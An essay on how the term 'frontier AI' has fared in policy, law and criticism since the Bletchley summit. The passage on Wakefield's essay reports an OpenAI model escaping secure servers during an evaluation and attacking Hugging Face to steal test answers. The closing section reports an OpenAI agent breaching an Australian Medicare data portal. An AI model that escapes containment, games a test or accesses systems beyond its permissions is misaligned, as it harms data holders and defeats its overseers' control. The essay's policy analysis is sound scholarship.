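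The UK's AI Safety Institute is a clearer case. When Sunak announced it in 2023, he said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Amnesty International staff doubted this at the time, and in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* they feared a focus on frontier models "at the cost of present-day risks". On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and will instead focus on the most serious risks, including chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

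The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also said that the institute's work "won't change". If so, the institute cannot have done much work on bias before, and Amnesty's fear had come true well before the name changed. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. Neither provides the enforcement and redress that civil society groups had demanded at Bletchley. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address such harms, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

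So a public body stopped working on one set of risks to concentrate on another, but it is less certain that frontier AI was the reason. The government's stated reasons were national security and growth. Kyle announced the change at a security conference, alongside a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic meant to help the economy grow. The government may also have wanted closer alignment with Washington, since the UK had joined the US that week in refusing to sign an international AI agreement in Paris, but Kyle's letter does not mention this motive. The security focus did not satisfy every critic of frontier AI companies. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf warned that superficial checks could clear frontier models for military use before they were ready, and did not mention bias.

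In the US, President Biden's executive order on AI addressed both sets of risks. Issued in the week of the Bletchley summit, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests and also dealt with discrimination. Amnesty's staff praised its attention to housing, policing, healthcare and work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of AI hype, later cited the order when he said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were reluctant to work together. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a deregulatory decision that set back both groups.

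The EU's delay looks at first more like a case of frontier AI displacing attention to present harms. The EU's AI Act puts duties on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, legislators provisionally agreed to amend the Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025, so the delay affected the rules closest to the critics' concerns.

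But the European Commission had proposed the delay to simplify rules for business, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Companies that build or use hiring software also had their own reasons to want more time. A critic who blames frontier AI would need some evidence that legislators delayed the high-risk duties to focus on it. The same amendment also addressed a present harm by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI apps that create fake nude images of real people.

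## How has the dispute over the term gone since Bletchley?

In 2024 some critics turned from the summit's agenda to the word "frontier" itself. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2024) argued that people have long used the word to excuse harm. Schneier is a security technologist, and the essay first appeared in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*.

Sanders and Schneier start with the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who in 1893 explained the American national character by westward expansion. Since the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick have described that frontier as a justification white settlers used for subjugating other people. Sanders and Schneier call the idea of open terrain a "permission structure" for exploitation. They see AI companies using it as gold miners did in 1840s California, where miners trespassed on public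 land and were still allowed to stake private claims. Companies trained models on copyrighted work before any court had settled whether they could. OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process training data that included descriptions of murder and child abuse.

The comparison is apt in places, but the essay gives no evidence that the word itself excused companies' conduct. The Kenyan work took place before "frontier AI" became a policy term in 2023. Uber and Airbnb, two of the essay's other examples, got round local taxi and hotel laws without it. The proposed remedies include ethical employment for data workers, stricter standards on bias and a public alternative to corporate AI, and the case for them would be just as good if everyone said "advanced AI" instead.

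Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, urged readers of the journal *AI and Ethics* to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, summarise the charge as being that the term promotes "a specific worldview". Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, compiled a list of rival definitions at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. One is a blunter form of the objection, that frontier AI is hype about hypothetical systems and distracts from AI's actual harms by focusing on existential risk.

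The UK government's definition of "frontier AI" included the models behind ChatGPT, so the first half of that claim was never true of it. The second half is that the term sidelines present harms, and a bad connotation can't establish that.

Governance researchers mostly noted the criticism and kept the term. Koessler and colleagues mention Helfrich in a footnote to a paper with "frontier AI" in its title. Schuett gives the criticism one sentence in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, noting that the term "has also been criticized". The two papers are hardly independent, since Schuett worked on both and Anderljung, a co-author of the first, led the 2023 white paper that helped to establish the term.

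They could reply that a stated definition matters more than a word's associations. That works for readers who look up the definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, records that some commenters on the draft were confused by "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" appearing side by side, while others liked the finer distinctions.

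### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Koessler and colleagues point out that the definition of frontier AI changed slightly, from "today's most advanced models" to "the most advanced models", so that the frontier would move as models improved. They also found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on how likely or severe a harm they would accept. Where companies had set limits, they had based them on what a model could do.

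The French government called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and organised it around public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Even the scientific report governments commissioned at Bletchley on the risks of frontier AI came out just before the summit as a report on general-purpose AI, with sections on bias, privacy and jobs.

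This was closer to the agenda the critics had wanted in 2023, and some funding followed, including an initial $400 million for Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest projects. But the closing statement was not binding and gave people harmed by algorithms no new means of redress. Making frontier AI less central to the agenda therefore did not by itself produce what civil society groups had asked for at Bletchley.

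India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused mostly on development and access, but companies still made voluntary "frontier AI" commitments there. They promised to share aggregated data about how people use AI and to improve testing across languages. Neither commitment concerns catastrophe, and the second addresses a present problem, since a model tested mainly in English may fail people who speak other languages.

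Ravindran and colleagues object to the frontier on different grounds. They think India should stop treating the largest models as the default, because access to computing power is its main constraint and public services need AI cheap enough to run for a very large population. They would define the task first, ask whether it needs AI, and then choose the smallest model that does it reliably. They suggest that this model can also be the "Frontier of AI". The signatories of the Bletchley communiqué had also wanted regulators to ask whether AI was the right tool, though more because of harm than cost.

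### What the law made of it

Companies can leave a term they use for themselves vague, but lawmakers have to specify whom a law covers. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists criteria that drafters can use, including measures of capability, the context of deployment, and technical inputs such as computing power. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one leaves dangerous models uncovered. By Maldonado's count, three US states and the European Union have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add a federal definition.

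California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the word "frontier", but the EU's AI Act does not. The New York column shows the bill as the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (as passed) | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term | Frontier model | Frontier model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
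| Compute threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations creates a presumption |
| Further test | Fullest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Also covers models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million | The Commission can designate other models |
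| Harm that matters | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |

The compute thresholds in American state law match the figures that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, in a paper with several company co-authors. President Biden's executive order used the same number of operations that autumn.

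The industry chose the name "frontier" for itself, but the law now also uses the term to restrict what those companies can do. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies faced no penalty for abandoning the promises made at Bletchley. A critic can still say that the new duties are light for companies of this size, or that they suit companies that already do most of what the law requires.

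The laws also confirm the objection about scope. California defines catastrophic risk as mass harm caused in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A hiring filter that rejected thousands of qualified women would fall outside this definition, even if the employer had built it on a frontier model.

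This gap is a problem only if no other law fills it, and California's record on that is mixed. In October 2025, weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots. But he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. He objected that the bill would burden businesses using even innocuous tools. That objection is about regulating ordinary software, and he could have made it without SB 53.

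The EU's approach shows that the choice of term matters little. Its top category covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, almost the same definition Bletchley used. The two differ on harms. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes threats to fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination by a leading model could in principle count. In practice, the EU's emphasis is closer to Bletchley's. Companies that sign its code of practice agree always to assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The AI Act covers hiring software separately, under high-risk duties that legislators have postponed.

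Compute thresholds have their own weakness. Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it only as a first filter, because regulators can measure it easily and early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Ravindran and colleagues give two reasons. Developers now get better results by letting a model compute more when it answers, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, can pass on reasoning skills without another giant training run. New York's clause on distilled models addresses distillation.

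Some newer definitions instead use a one-year window to compare models' performance. The Frontier Model Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Unlike the Forum's 2023 wording, this clearly covers existing models. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly includes models and systems up to a year behind the best. The group is small under either definition. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, counted seven such models at publication. Models still drop out of the category as their rivals improve.

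### New targets in 2025

By 2025 the AI Now Institute was aiming much of its criticism at another term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of thinking. Its report *Artificial Power* called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a technology that can solve climate change is always supposedly a year or two away, its backers can justify almost any harm or expense, and governments have an excuse to leave present systems alone. The promise also sustains investment in data and computing power, which a few companies control.

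The institute thought warnings of existential risk had much the same effect, since they make AI look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. It also wanted nurses and parents to have a say in how hospitals and schools use AI, and feared that talk of AGI would lead to technologists making those decisions instead.

The complaint that a label refers to imaginary systems fits AGI better than frontier AI, since people could already use frontier models. But later results have weakened part of the case. The institute wrote of the "shallowness" of current models and dismissed a leading mathematics test as a narrow measure. Ravindran and colleagues recount that in 2026 about 10,000 coordinated OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The point about who gains from the promise of AGI does not depend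 on the models being weak, and if anything it matters more when they are strong.

Others repeated the older argument about attention. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contrasts governments that "convene frontier-AI taskforces" with warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance, whose protection depends on outdated law. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp reject debates built around AGI but say the organisation takes both current and long-term risks seriously.

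The most practical proposal came from two American consumer and privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, wanted lawmakers to stop saying "AI" when they mean a particular product. They prefer "automated systems" as the umbrella term and list dozens of kinds beneath it, from résumé scanners and rent-pricing algorithms to facial recognition. Each harm should then get its own rule. They would criminalise sexual deepfakes made without consent, require developers of decision systems to test for accuracy and bias before sale, and ban chatbots from conducting therapy. (The US government has since gone the other way: an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition, according to Arnold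 & Porter's *What's In A Name?*.)

Williams and Winters argue that vague language makes every bill look like a vote on technological progress, which helps companies block it. They also complain that lawmakers group new technologies with unknown risks together with systems whose harms have been documented for years. This complaint supports having a separate category for frontier models. SB 53 fits their approach fairly well because it names a type of technology and a set of harms. By their reasoning, the critics' problem would be the lack of laws for the other systems, and the word "frontier" could stay.

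Dean Ball, an American policy writer, defended prioritizing frontier AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that few companies build such systems, so the law can keep track of them without a large, rapid expansion of the state. Those companies also lead their industry, so their practices are likely to become the benchmark for others. He also thought society is likely to be least prepared for what happens at the frontier.

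The first reason is a strong argument for starting with AI developers, since a regulator can visit a handful of them far more easily than every employer with a hiring filter. It does little to show which harms are worse, though, and a government that always starts with the easiest companies to find may never reach the employers. The benchmark argument is also limited, because better testing for weapons knowledge at OpenAI will not show a benefits office how to check its fraud scores for bias. Ball's scheme would rely on private bodies to set standards and would protect developers that join from some lawsuits, which is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about regulatory capture.

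### A label for danger

In July 2026, *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) attacked the term from the opposite direction, arguing that it had become a tool for restricting AI. Wakefield, a geographer who has studied how ideas of climate crisis shape government, compares the frontier model with the "planetary boundaries" of climate science. In both cases, she says, experts mark a threshold, place catastrophe beyond it and gain authority by keeping everyone else back. "Frontier" once meant the leading edge, but since 2023 it has come to suggest something like an atomic bomb, which only AI companies and safety organisations know how to handle.

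Like Sanders and Schneier, she draws on Turner's history, but she wants more of the frontier spirit, not less. They feared that the word would let companies do as they pleased, while she fears that it will keep out amateurs and artists and leave powerful AI as "a closed corporate service". In both accounts a few companies end up in control, so the capture argument has supporters who want opposite policies.

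Wakefield is right that "frontier model" became a formal safety category around 2023, but she goes too far when she says that being one now means being dangerous. The Forum's definition, which she quotes, lets a model qualify on ordinary performance benchmarks alone. Her own essay also shows that not all the dangers are "speculative catastrophes" of the kind she finds in climate politics. It opens with an unreleased OpenAI model that broke out of secure servers during an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

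### The frontier in present use

Bletchley treated loss of control as a matter for future systems, but by 2026 milder failures of control were already causing harm. In June of that year an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

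This case fits both sides' lists of harms, because a privacy breach at a public service is the kind of everyday harm that civil society groups had listed before Bletchley, and a frontier system acting outside its proper limits caused it.

Definitions have begun to reflect the criticism. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, counts agents, groups of agents and robots built on leading models as frontier AI, and sets no compute threshold. In its account, risk depends partly on "depth of deployment", and the boundary of the frontier shifts with a system's tools and permissions. This covers much of what the Ada Lovelace Institute said about context in 2023. The definition also includes models that lead in a specialised field, whereas the main 2023 definitions required models to be general.

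Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had questioned the claim that OpenAI coined the term, co-led the project. The contributors came from universities and civil society, but also from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, so companies still help define the category. Even so, the report ranks crime and misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they are already causing harm. Catastrophic risks need to be assessed in advance because nobody yet understands well what would trigger them.

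A basic hiring filter or benefits score would still fall outside even this definition, because such software is far from the frontier of capability in its field. The law also does not yet fully cover the harms that the definition now includes. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a frontier model is a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach would probably not have met that test if the portal had been in California.
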